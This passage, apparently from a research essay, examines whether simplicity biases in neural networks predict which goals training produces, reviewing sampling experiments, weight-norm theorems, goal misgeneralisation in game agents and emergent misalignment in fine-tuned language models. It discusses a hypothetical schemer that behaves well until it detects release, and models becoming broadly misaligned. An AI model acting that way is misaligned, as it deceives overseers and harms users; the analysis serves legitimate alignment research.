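Mingard and colleagues tested this by predicting what training would produce. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. If it is wrong on 10% of inputs, for example, it fits 64 examples about once in 850 tries. They multiplied this probability by the function's frequency among random networks to predict its share among trained ones. They then grouped functions by complexity and compared the predictions with 1,000 runs of gradient descent. The predictions agreed well with the results for three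 different correct functions, several sizes of training set, and both the strong and the weak bias.

The grouping limits what we can conclude about goals. If two goals lead to functions of about equal complexity, both functions are in the same group, so the agreement doesn't show that training produces them in the same proportions as random sampling would.

Other researchers have compared the two methods by accuracy on new data, with conflicting results. The dispute is over the volume hypothesis, the claim that among parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up much more space than those that don't, so gradient descent finds them mainly because there are more of them. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, describe one earlier experiment in which randomly chosen networks did worse than trained ones, and another in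 which they usually did as well or better. The first used at most 32 training examples and the second used many more, so Pakman and colleagues studied training set sizes between the two.

Simple guessing would almost certainly fail there, since a guesser who chose uniformly at random among ten possible labels would get 600 examples right with a probability of 10^(−600). Pakman and colleagues instead used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from physics that takes a random walk through the possible networks. Each step changes a few weights and measures the accuracy on training and test data. The algorithm penalises combinations of accuracies that the walk has visited often, and adjusts the penalties until the walk visits every combination about equally often. Combinations shared by more networks need larger penalties, so the final penalties show how common each combination is.

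The experiments used three small networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. The longest run took 645 hours. The table gives the average accuracy of the three networks on new images. "Random" is the most common accuracy among all networks that fit the training data perfectly.

| Images | Training examples | Random | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 29.6% | 57.8% | 28.2 |
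| Handwritten digits | 300 | 68.6% | 82.0% | 13.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 600 | 75.0% | 87.7% | 12.7 |
| Clothing | 30 | 32.5% | 57.9% | 25.4 |
| Clothing | 300 | 61.9% | 75.6% | 13.7 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.0% | 75.7% | 8.7 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent's advantage generally shrinks as the training set grows, which would explain the earlier disagreement. But for the deepest of the three networks, its advantage on digits rose from 8.3 points at 300 examples to 12.6 at 600.

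Whether gradient descent's advantage grows with more examples can also depend on the measure. With 30 examples of the digits, random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as trained ones, and with 600 they made twice as many, so the advantage grew by that measure. On the clothing images, it shrank by either measure.

So random sampling predicts much of what training does in these networks, but training consistently reaches solutions that are unusual among those that fit the training data. Nobody has run this comparison on anything like a modern language model. Even two networks that are right equally often on test images can differ in situations the test doesn't include.

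### Parity and sensitivity to the input

If networks favour low Kolmogorov complexity in particular, they should favour functions with short programs even when those functions are unusual in other ways. Parity is a good test. It is 1 if a list of bits contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. A short loop can compute it for a list of any length, but flipping any one bit changes the answer.

A function's average sensitivity is the number of inputs that would each change the output if flipped alone, averaged over all combinations of input values. With seven inputs, a function that always outputs 0 has an average sensitivity of 0, one that copies the first input has 1, one chosen at random has about 3.5, and parity has 7, the maximum.

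The table compares parity with a typical random function when there are 20 inputs, using four measures of simplicity.

| Measure | Parity of 20 inputs | Typical random function |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | One short loop | About 1,050,000 bits |
| Pieces in a Lempel–Ziv description of the table | About 40 | About 50,000 |
| AND, OR and NOT gates needed | At most 76 | More than 50,000 |
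| Average sensitivity | 20 | 10 |

Parity is extremely simple by the first three measures and as complicated as possible by the fourth. Experiments with seven inputs can't separate the measures very well. A Lempel–Ziv description of parity's 128-bit table has 13 pieces, compared with around 20 for a random table, so parity would be rare in a sample under either kind of bias. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that a function's probability was related to its Lempel–Ziv complexity, the length of the shortest logical formula for it, and two measures of its sensitivity.

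Random parameters would rarely give parity because relatively few parameter settings compute it. A network can compute parity by adding up the inputs and then mapping totals of 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on to outputs that alternate between 0 and 1. This requires nearly equal weights on all the inputs, and later layers that switch at the right totals. If one weight differs too much from the others, many of the outputs will be wrong. Many more settings compute a function that depends mainly on one or two inputs.

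Bhattamishra and colleagues (2023) found the same tendency in transformers. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and Their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, they compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one step at a time. With random parameters, transformers were more biased than LSTMs towards functions of low sensitivity. During training, both learned low-sensitivity functions first, and the transformers ended up with less sensitive functions. Transformers also did almost perfectly on functions that depend on only a few of many inputs, even when some training labels were wrong.

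In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) offer an explanation. They prove that transformers whose output depends on many parts of the input sit at isolated points in parameter space, where a small change to the parameters spoils the function. Gradient descent is unlikely to find such points or stay at them.

This preference can oppose the universal prior. Compare the parity of 40 inputs with the parity of an arbitrary four of them. There are 91,390 ways to choose the four, so a program for the four-input parity needs about 16 extra bits to record which ones it uses. The universal prior therefore favours the parity of all 40 by roughly 90,000 to 1. But the parity of all 40 has an average sensitivity of 40, while the four-input parity has an average sensitivity of 4, and the experiments on transformers indicate that they would learn the four-input parity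 much more easily.

### Agreement with one compressor

In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg objects to treating the results of Mingard and colleagues as evidence about the universal prior. Their experiments show that, under certain conditions, some networks have a prior resembling the one corresponding to a popular compression algorithm. He accepts that this is interesting and possibly significant, especially if the same prior suits real data. But every computable prediction method corresponds to some code, so every one has a simplicity bias by some measure. Even a network that strongly preferred parity to constant functions would have a simplicity bias relative to a code that gives parity a short codeword.

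Other measures gave similar results, so the findings don't depend on the Lempel–Ziv algorithm in particular. Mingard and colleagues can fairly cite this against the worry that they chose the compressor to suit the network. It doesn't show that the networks follow K, because all the measures are computable, unlike K, and they agree mostly on easy cases, such as a constant table against a patternless one. Valle Pérez and colleagues point out that the measures differ in which regularities they detect.

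Sampling experiments also can't test many of the cases where K differs from a compressor's estimate of it. Consider a function of 20 inputs whose table of about a million bits comes from a 1,000-bit program that generates random-looking digits. A Lempel–Ziv compressor couldn't shorten the table. The universal prior gives this function a probability of at least about 2^(−1,000), and a prior based on the compressor gives it about 2^(−1,000,000). The first probability is vastly larger, but both are too small for the function to appear in any sample of random networks.

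In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, an earlier version of their paper, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) wrote that much more work was needed to decide whether the links to Solomonoff's theory were "superficial or profound". Sterkenburg advises treating the measured bias as a starting point and asking which kinds of data it is appropriate for. For goals, we would have to ask whether the bias favours one goal over another when both fit the training data, and a resemblance to the universal prior in easy cases doesn't answer that.

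### Small weights and short programs

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that for certain networks, the smallest weights that can compute a function depend on K itself, the length of the function's shortest program, rather than on a compressor's estimate of K. Weight size matters because developers usually train networks with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so that large weights survive only if they improve performance.

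The networks are looped transformers, which apply the same layers over and over for as long as the computation needs, and which gain one more position of working memory at each step. Every weight is a multiple of some fixed precision δ, up to a fixed maximum. For a function f with Kolmogorov complexity K(f), the theorem states that

min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f).

On the left, θ is the list of weights in a network that computes f, and ‖θ‖ₚᵖ is the sum of their absolute values, each raised to the power p. With p = 2 this is the sum of squares, the quantity that weight decay usually shrinks. Dividing by δᵖ makes the smallest possible non-zero weight count as 1, so if all the non-zero weights have that size, the left side is the number of non-zero weights. The symbol ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows without limit.

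The first half of the proof turns a network into a program. Suppose the network has N non-zero weights. At most N of its units receive any input, and we can delete the rest. We describe what remains by listing the position and value of each non-zero weight. Each position takes about log₂ N bits, and the values and some bookkeeping add an amount proportional to the norm, for a total of about N log₂ N bits. A fixed program can read this list and run the network, so K(f) is at most about N log₂ N. N must therefore be at least about K(f) / log₂ K(f).

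The second half turns a program into a network. Each weight can take only a few values and so holds little information by itself, so Musat stores the whole program in the pattern of zero and non-zero weights in a square grid. There are about 2¹⁷⁷ ways to place ten identical weights in a grid with a million positions, so their positions can store about 177 bits, or nearly 18 bits per weight. A small circuit with one counter for the row and another for the column reads one grid entry on each pass through the loop and copies the program into working memory. Another part of the network, whose size doesn't depend on the program, is a universal machine that runs it. For a program of n bits, the grid needs about n / log₂ n non-zero weights, and the size of the reading circuit becomes negligible relative to this as n grows.

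Musat also concludes that, if weight decay is set to the correct strength, the network with the lowest possible total of prediction error and weight penalty describes the data almost as briefly as the best hypothesis under the universal prior. More precisely, the ratio of the two total description lengths approaches 1.

### Why the theorem cannot rank two goals

Two quantities whose ratio approaches 1 can still differ by a large amount. If a function has K = 1,000,000 bits, K / log₂ K is about 50,172. Adding 50 bits to K, the most that Carlsmith thinks a schemer's goal might save, raises this by only about 2.3. If the true minimum norm differed from the formula by 1%, the error would be about 500, over 200 times the effect of the 50 bits. To reliably rank two functions that differ by 50 bits, the formula would have to be accurate to within a few thousandths of one percent, and the theorem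 doesn't guarantee that for any particular K.

The grid construction's error is much larger than 1% at this size. For a program of a million bits, Musat's formulas give about 375,000 non-zero weights in the grid, over seven times K / log₂ K. Even at a trillion bits, they give about twice K / log₂ K, which is still far from the limit. The theorem needs only the limit, and a cleverer construction might do better at these sizes.

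The theorem also holds for every choice of reference machine, because switching machines changes K by at most a constant, which makes no difference to the ratio in the limit. So if one machine makes the ratings goal simpler and another makes the user goal simpler, the theorem holds for both, and we can't use it to predict which ranking the network would follow.

The result about weight decay has the same gap. It compares total lengths, and Musat notes that the two methods need not choose the same function. If the best description of the data takes a million bits, a description 1% longer adds 10,000 bits, which could easily exceed the difference in length between two goals.

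All these results are about the best possible network. Musat does not analyse whether gradient descent finds it, and no algorithm can be guaranteed to, because a program that computed the minimum norm for every string would lead to the same contradiction as a program that computes K.

The theorem requires the networks to be Turing-complete, meaning that they can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. A transformer that passes its input once through a fixed stack of layers is not Turing-complete. Musat expects the theorem to extend to most looped designs, and notes that transformers become Turing-complete when they can write out intermediate steps before answering, as many current language models do. The theorem may therefore apply to a whole reasoning process, though not to a single pass through the layers.

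### Random weights and the universal prior

The theorem concerns the smallest network for each function. It would support the sampling experiments more directly if random weights also produced functions with roughly the probabilities that the universal prior assigns them. Musat looked into whether they do for looped transformers and got a partial negative result.

Suppose we draw every weight independently and let the network grow. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the chance of getting a network with a small norm goes to zero. If the expected number stays finite, almost no network outputs anything. Output requires at least one unit with both a non-zero incoming weight and a non-zero weight connecting it to the output, and a few non-zero weights scattered over a huge network almost never include such a pair. With an average of 1,000 non-zero weights among a trillion,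 Musat's bound implies that the chance of a network outputting anything or halting is at most two in a million.

So the obvious way of choosing random weights doesn't reproduce a prior over short programs. The case with unlimited non-zero weights is still open, because a function could be probable without coming from a network with a small norm. Musat also points out that giving each function a probability that falls exponentially with its minimum norm doesn't fix the problem, because the norm grows only as K / log₂ K while the number of functions grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so the probabilities would add up to infinity.

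This doesn't contradict Mingard and colleagues, whose networks had no loops and a fixed, small size. But the experiments and the theorem don't confirm each other either. The experiments showed something like a universal prior in networks that can't run arbitrary programs. For networks that can, the theorem links K to the smallest weights, and the attempt to extend it to random weights failed in the cases Musat could settle.

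### Circuit size as a more modest target

Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, proved a weaker kind of result for residual networks (ResNets), a more ordinary type of network. Each layer of a ResNet adds a correction to the previous layer's output, and the network doesn't loop. Jacot relates these networks to circuit size, the number of AND, OR and NOT gates needed to compute a function to a given accuracy.

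A circuit needs a separate gate for every operation, whereas a program can repeat an instruction a million times without getting longer. Circuit size is therefore closer to a measure that counts running time as well as program length. Jacot presents minimising circuit size as a weaker version of the ideal of minimising K, and argues that it gives much worse results only for tasks where the running time is far greater than the program length. Circuit size suits ordinary networks better than K does, because these networks have a limited number of layers.

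Jacot's measure of a network's complexity adds up the sizes of its weights, counting a weight more if it has more influence on the output. If the total is small, we can delete most of the connections at random, strengthen the ones that remain, and still get nearly the same output. We can then convert the smaller network into a small circuit. Conversely, Jacot shows how to combine a series of increasingly accurate circuits into one ResNet with a small total.

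The two directions don't match exactly, because converting a circuit into a ResNet and back can square the number of gates in the worst case. If the smallest circuit for a task has 1,000 gates, minimising Jacot's measure guarantees only a circuit of up to about a million gates, leaving aside constants and some smaller terms. Jacot thinks the gap may be partly real and not just a weakness of the proof, because the measure also controls how smoothly each intermediate step of the network depends on the one before.

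Jacot's measure also depends on how smooth the whole function is. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at some threshold needs only a small circuit, but it isn't smooth enough to have a finite value under the measure. For random functions with many inputs, smoothness and ease of computation are largely unrelated, so a network that minimises the measure trades one against the other. Like Musat, Jacot leaves it to future work to prove that gradient descent finds the minimum.

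### Where the experiments and theorems agree and conflict

Both kinds of evidence suggest that neural networks disfavour functions with no pattern. Random networks rarely compute a random table, and computing one takes large weights and large circuits. Experiments on weight decay fit this too. In grokking, which Musat mentions, a network first memorises its training examples and then, after much more training with weight decay, starts to get new cases right. This is what we would expect if a rule needs smaller weights than a list of memorised answers and training gradually finds the smaller weights.

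The theorems and experiments conflict over functions like parity. Parity has a short program and a small circuit, so a looped transformer can compute it with few non-zero weights, however many inputs there are. If training always found the smallest weights, it should learn parity easily. In practice transformers have trouble with it, apparently because a function's sensitivity affects how easily gradient descent can reach it. The theorems are about which networks would be best under a given penalty, whereas the experiments are about which ones are common or easy to reach. When they differ, the experiments are more useful for predicting what a trained system will do.

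The measures agree for some pairs of functions. In the faulty scoring software example, the simpler function, "never make a false report", also has the lower sensitivity (0 against 1) and the smaller circuit, so all the measures favour it.

A bias towards low sensitivity doesn't protect much against scheming, however. Suppose a system behaves well unless it sees all of ten separate signs that its developers have released it. It misbehaves at only one of the 1,024 possible combinations of those signs, so its average sensitivity to them is about 0.02, compared with 0 for a system that always behaves well. The rule for switching is also short. A bias towards either low sensitivity or short rules might therefore only slightly favour the system that always behaves well, and training wouldn't expose the difference because the ten signs would never all appear together.

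## Experiments in which several goals fit the same training

Researchers can test which goal a system learns by deliberately training it on tasks where two or more goals earn the same reward, then putting it in a situation where those goals lead to different actions. The best-known experiments of this kind use small game-playing agents, and more recent ones use language models.

### CoinRun

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for collecting a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall. On these levels, an agent could earn full reward by trying to collect the coin, reach the wall or keep moving right. They then moved the coin to random places. The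 agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for something other than the intended goal.

An agent that ignores the coin still bumps into it often. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

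To test whether the agent's goal was to reach the end wall or to move right, Langosco's team let agents walk through the wall. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right. The network had a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that chooses actions. But the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and a coin had no discernible effect on it. An observer who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would therefore have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

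Langosco and colleagues report the same behaviour across multiple random seeds, without giving a number. They expected agents to learn substitutes that are easier to learn than the intended goal, perhaps because the substitutes use simpler features, but they did not measure any goal's complexity. "Move right" looks shorter than "go to the coin", which has to specify what a coin looks like, so the universal prior might well have favoured it. The critic would be harder to explain this way, since "reach the wall" also has to specify what a wall looks like.

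### How often the goals have to disagree

Agents do much better if training sometimes separates the goals. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels was enough to greatly reduce the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, and the agent then collected coins placed anywhere in the level.

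In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how common separating levels must be to change where agents go. In their main maze, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese that usually lies in the top-left corner. They placed the cheese elsewhere in a share of levels ranging from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and trained eight agents at each setting. With ordinary training, agents kept heading for the corner until the share reached about 10%. In another maze, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, a share of about 1% was enough to stop agents heading for the dish.

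These thresholds are hard to reconcile with a literal use of Bayes' rule. Suppose an agent trains on a million levels, 1% of which place the cheese away from the corner. If each of those 10,000 levels counted only one bit against the corner goal, the total would be 10,000 bits, far more than any likely difference in description length between the two goals. But ordinary training maximises average reward, and an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 1% of that reward.

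Abdel Sadek and colleagues turn this into a theorem. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the share of separating levels is at most ε, then some policy within ε of the best average reward pursues the wrong goal after release. The theorem shows that this can happen but not how likely it is, because it leaves out inductive bias.

Their remedy is to train on levels where the agent has high regret, meaning it earns much less than it could. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese is away from the corner, so it trains on more of those levels. The most advanced version, which calculated the exact best possible score for each level, worked at every non-zero share they tested. To use this remedy, developers must be able to produce separating situations and reward the right behaviour in them. In the earlier example of faulty scoring software, they would have to notice the fault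 first.

### Colour, shape and the random seed

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. In test mazes containing a yellow gem and a red line, the agents went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This looked like a preference for colour over shape. Colour might be preferred because it is simpler, since agents observe it directly but have to work out shape from many pixels.

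*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) describes training over 1,000 agents in a simplified maze to examine this more closely. The researchers found that the original software shrank each picture before the agent saw it, which made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects to remove this difference, then trained 100 agents to find a yellow line, varying only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the training mazes. Most agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but several had no preference. When the red line was replaced with a green one, many agents preferred the line.

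Choosing simply by colour would not explain why a green line attracted agents more than a red one. The agents receive pictures as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents relying on the green grid preferred the green line, while those relying on the red grid preferred the gem. When they trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds and offered a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. Agents' choices in that test accounted for about 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the gem to a red line.

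"Go to what is bright in the red grid" and "go to what is bright in the green grid" should have programs of almost the same length on any ordinary machine. Under the universal prior, we would therefore expect an even split, which is close to what happened on black backgrounds. But we can predict this only if we know that these are the candidate goals. An observer who compared "find yellow things" with "find lines" would have measured the lengths of two descriptions that many of the agents apparently did not use.

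The researchers also trained 512 agents to find a white line, again changing only the seed. Exactly one of them was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Odds of about 1 in 512 correspond to a 9-bit difference in length under the universal prior. A developer who trains one large model draws only once from a distribution like this, so even a correct prior would leave some chance of an unusual goal.

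### Predicting preferences from an agent's training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict preferences without measuring complexity. They trained 298 maze agents, each with a single seed, to find one coloured shape or two in succession. Some mazes also contained a distracting object. They tested every agent on all 276 possible pairs of objects made from four colours and six shapes. In these mazes shape generally mattered more than colour, the reverse of the earlier result. Judging which feature is simpler by which one agents follow would therefore give opposite answers in the two cases.

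In the model, every feature has a value, and an object is worth the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises those values until the total reaches a target, and more noticeable features take a larger share of the increase.

Suppose the target value is 10, and 80% of any increase goes to shape and 20% to colour. Training on a red cross gives "cross" a value of 8 and "red" a value of 2. If the agent next trains on a black cross, that object already has a value of 8, so only 2 is left to add and "black" gains just 0.4. An agent trained only on black crosses would have given "black" a value of 2. In the real agents too, features learned early kept their value and limited how much new ones gained.

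Brown and Young fitted the model's 57 parameters to the agents' behaviour. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. These predictions come from observing similar agents, not from program length. They also depend on the order of training, whereas Bayes' rule gives the same answer whatever order the evidence arrives in. But order had little effect overall, since a version of the model that ignored it did almost as well.

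### Measuring the complexity of visual cues

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) estimated complexity directly. The researchers trained networks to classify pictures in which colour, shape, size and orientation always changed together, so any one of these cues was enough to classify them perfectly. They then tested the networks on pictures where the cues disagreed. Three kinds of network, each trained ten times, all relied mainly on colour. When the researchers left colour out, the networks used size.

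To explain this order, they looked for the smallest network of one standard type that could learn to classify by each cue. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600, shape 17,600 and orientation more than 273,000. This ranking matches the order in which a network of the same type relied on the cues. However, when they measured how far they could move a network's weights before further training changed its preferred cue, shape came ahead of size.

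Scimeca and colleagues call their estimate the Kolmogorov complexity of a cue, but it depends on the type of network. Colour can't be simpler than shape for networks in general, since Brown and Young's agents were also convolutional networks and generally followed shape. Scimeca and colleagues could have calculated the parameter counts before the main experiment, but they used the counts to explain preferences they had already observed.

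### Which feature a network uses as data grow

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, went further and calculated when a network should switch from one feature to another. They treat a network as if it chose between rules by minimum description length. For a rule that takes L bits to describe and leaves an average of ℓ bits to specify each label, the total length for N examples is

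total = L + N × ℓ.

With few examples, L matters most and a simple, inaccurate rule gives the shortest total. A longer but more accurate rule takes over at

N = (L₂ − L₁) / (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂),

where 1 is the simple rule and 2 the accurate one.

In one test, the network had to decide whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. The digits were red or green, and the colour indicated the right answer 75% of the time. Specifying the right answer takes about 0.81 bits per example if we know only the colour, and none if we can read the digit perfectly. If the rule for reading digits were 4,000 bits longer than the rule for colour (an invented figure), the network should switch from colour to digits at about 4,930 examples.

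To estimate L for a feature, the researchers shuffled everything else in the pictures so that only this feature predicted the label. They trained networks from scratch on more and more of these examples and measured each network's loss on the next batch. Their estimate of L is the total of these losses in excess of the final network's loss. A feature therefore counts as simple if the network can learn it from few examples.

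They then trained networks on the original pictures, with all the features present, and measured which feature the networks relied on. The networks were small, and they averaged the results over ten runs for datasets of up to 500 examples and over three runs for larger ones. Across all the settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The real networks switched gradually, relying partly on both features near the predicted point.

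More data sometimes led networks away from the feature the researchers wanted. In another test, reading the digit gave the right answer only 85% of the time. A network could do better by memorising 100 random patterns at the edge of the pictures, which revealed how to interpret the colour. Networks trained on intermediate amounts of data relied on the digits, but those trained on more relied on the patterns. If the patterns changed after training, the networks that relied on them would do worse than those trained on less data.

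This is good evidence that a suitable measure of length can predict which feature a network will use. But Marty and colleagues obtained the lengths by training the same kind of network on one feature at a time, so the lengths depend on that network and not on a universal machine. The formula also works only if the rules differ in accuracy. If two goals fit the training record equally well, then ℓ₁ = ℓ₂ and the goals can differ only in L, but the experiment didn't test differences in L as small as 12 bits.

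### Features that a language model already has

Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes some complicated features easy to learn, because the network has already learned most of what it needs. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested a similar idea on GPT-2 in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. They rewarded the model for writing a positive continuation of a film review if the prompt had a target feature, and a negative continuation otherwise. In one task the target was a rating above 6 out of 10. A second feature, the word "review" in front of the rating, appeared in training prompts whenever the target did.

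Before this training, the researchers measured how many bits it took to teach a simple classifier to detect each feature from the pretrained model. They took this measure and the hypothesis from earlier work on another kind of training. As they expected, the model relied more on the target when it was relatively easy to detect. When the target was harder to detect, they had to include more prompts that had the second feature without the target. Depending on the task, these had to make up 1%, 5% or 50% of the training prompts before the second feature stopped misleading the model.

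Cruz and colleagues fixed their measure in advance and accounted for what the model had already learned, so the measure resembles conditional complexity given the pretrained model. But they compared the two lengths as a ratio, whereas the universal prior depends on their difference. Lengths of 10 and 20 bits have the same ratio as lengths of 1,000 and 2,000 bits, but the prior gives odds of about a thousand to one in the first case and about 10^301 to one in the second. Their result therefore supports the prior's ranking but not its odds. They also left out runs in which the model failed to learn the basic task.

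*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) describes 3,471 fine-tuning runs on 13 versions of the language model RoBERTa, pretrained on varying amounts of text. The fine-tuning examples fitted both a linguistic feature of the sentences and a superficial one, so a model could learn either. The models could represent both kinds of feature after relatively little pretraining, but they began to favour linguistic features only after pretraining on more than a billion words. So a network may be able to represent a feature and still not use it when another feature also fits the training examples. Each feature's Kolmogorov complexity on a fixed machine is the same for all 13 models, so it can't explain the change in preference.

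### Bad medical advice and general misalignment

Recent work has found that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can also make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In the medical case, the model seems able to fit the training data either by giving bad advice only on medical questions or by behaving badly in general.

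Turner, Soligo and colleagues investigated why models learn the general solution in *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy* (2025). After training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, their model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. They first tried to get a narrow solution by adding good advice on other subjects. The model still became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. They had to dilute the bad advice 1 to 12 to eliminate the general misalignment, and the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

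They succeeded by adding a penalty to the training loss for how far the model's output probabilities on non-medical subjects moved from those of the original chat model. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a weaker penalty, some models also seemed narrow, but general misalignment appeared when the researchers scaled up the weight changes from training. These models had learned the general solution too weakly for the test to detect it.

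The researchers then compared narrow and general solutions in three set-ups, which ranged from a single vector added to the model's internal state to larger adjustments of its weights. They multiplied each solution's parameters by different amounts and measured its loss on the bad medical advice. The general solution reached a lower loss with a smaller weight norm, which is the overall size of the learned change. It was also more stable, in that its loss rose more slowly when they added random noise to the parameters. When they removed the penalty from a model that had learned the narrow solution and continued training, the model went back to the general solution.

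A model trained to give bad medical advice does better on that very task by behaving badly everywhere. In the online discussion of the post, one of its authors suggested that this is because a narrow model has to recognise medical questions, and the loss function penalises occasional mistakes heavily. Suppose the narrow model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9 on 95% of medical questions, but mistakes the other 5% for non-medical questions and gives it a probability of 0.001. Its average loss is about 0.64 bits. A general model that always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.7 has a loss of 0.51 bits, although its average probability is lower. Another commenter doubted this explanation because models are very good at recognising medical questions, and the authors have not settled the matter.

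The general solution has a lower loss, so the two solutions do not fit the data equally well, and training would tend to favour the general one even without any preference for simplicity.

### Why a generic reference machine would not have predicted this

"Give bad advice" is probably shorter than "give bad advice if the question is medical" on most machines, because it leaves out a condition. In that limited sense, Kolmogorov complexity gives the right ranking. But the data also fit "give bad advice about health and money", "say false things" and "act like a villain". Nobody can calculate the lengths of these goals accurately enough to rank them.

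Turner, Soligo and colleagues point out that people don't put bad medical advice in the same class as talk of world domination. In the pretrained model, one small change produces both. Measuring complexity on a generic machine would not reveal this, because it depends on how pretraining arranged the model's concepts. The relevant quantity is closer to K(new behaviour | chat model), and the weight norm of the change is a rough substitute for it. Musat's theorem applies to whole looped networks, not to small additions to a pretrained one, so it doesn't make the substitute exact. The researchers already knew that models learned the general solution, so they did not use the norm to predict that outcome. They leave open why models develop such a broad concept of misalignment.

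Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, did make a prediction from the original model. They fine-tuned models in 12 combinations of model and dataset, and tested them on 822 prompts. For each prompt, they measured how far its representation in the original model was from the average of the training prompts. Models behaved worse on prompts closer to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and bad behaviour. This figure somewhat overstates the relationship, because they averaged results over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation, though they found the pattern across many layers.

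They also rewrote advice as code and code as advice, keeping the content the same. This reduced misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. A prior over goals such as "give bad medical advice" does not obviously explain the reduction, because the goal is the same in either format.

These results also cast doubt on the idea of one general solution. Soligo, Turner and others had found that models trained on different kinds of harmful advice had a similar internal "misalignment direction", and that removing it reduced bad behaviour. Li and colleagues took a direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from 4.48% to 15.28%, whereas removing the medical model's own direction reduced them to 1.30%.

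*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the phenomenon is also fragile. A few good examples at first seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately, but this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. After the researchers removed that difference, they could again make the models misaligned and realign them repeatedly. If answer length can change the result this much, it is risky to explain a single outcome by the simplicity of a goal.

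### Predictions and explanations after the fact

The table lists what researchers used to predict or explain the solution that each set of systems learned.

| Experiment | Basis for the prediction or explanation | When it was available |
|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | Ease of learning, not measured | After the result |
| Ramanauskas and Şimşek | The colour grid an agent relied on | After the result |
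| Brown and Young | A model fitted to other agents | Before testing on new kinds of training |
| Scimeca and colleagues | Smallest network that learns the cue | After the result |
| Marty and colleagues | Bits needed to learn each feature alone | Independent of the result |
| Cruz and colleagues | Bits needed to detect each feature in the pretrained model | Before the result |
| Turner, Soligo and colleagues | Loss, weight norm and stability | After the result |
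| Li and colleagues | Distance in the original model | Before fine-tuning, but with the layer chosen afterwards |

We can easily find a sense in which the solution a system learned was the simpler one. If the CoinRun agents had gone for the coin, we could have said that one object is simpler than a route through the level. Carlsmith's warning about trivial simplicity applies here, because an explanation that would fit either outcome gives us no reason to expect one over the other. To test a simplicity prior, researchers would have to do three things before training the system: choose a measure of simplicity, calculate it for every candidate goal and predict which goal the system will learn.

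The experiments by Cruz and Marty come closest to this standard, and both support some form of simplicity bias. Both measure simplicity by how easily a particular network learns or detects a feature. None of the successful predictions in the table used program length on a general-purpose reference machine.

### From behaviour on a test to a goal

These experiments show how systems behave on the tested inputs, and attributing a goal to them is a further interpretation. The CoinRun agent might represent the right-hand end of the level as something to reach, or it might have a habit of moving right whenever nothing is in the way. Different combinations of planner and reward can produce the same behavior, so testing the agent on more levels of the same kind would not show which explanation is correct.

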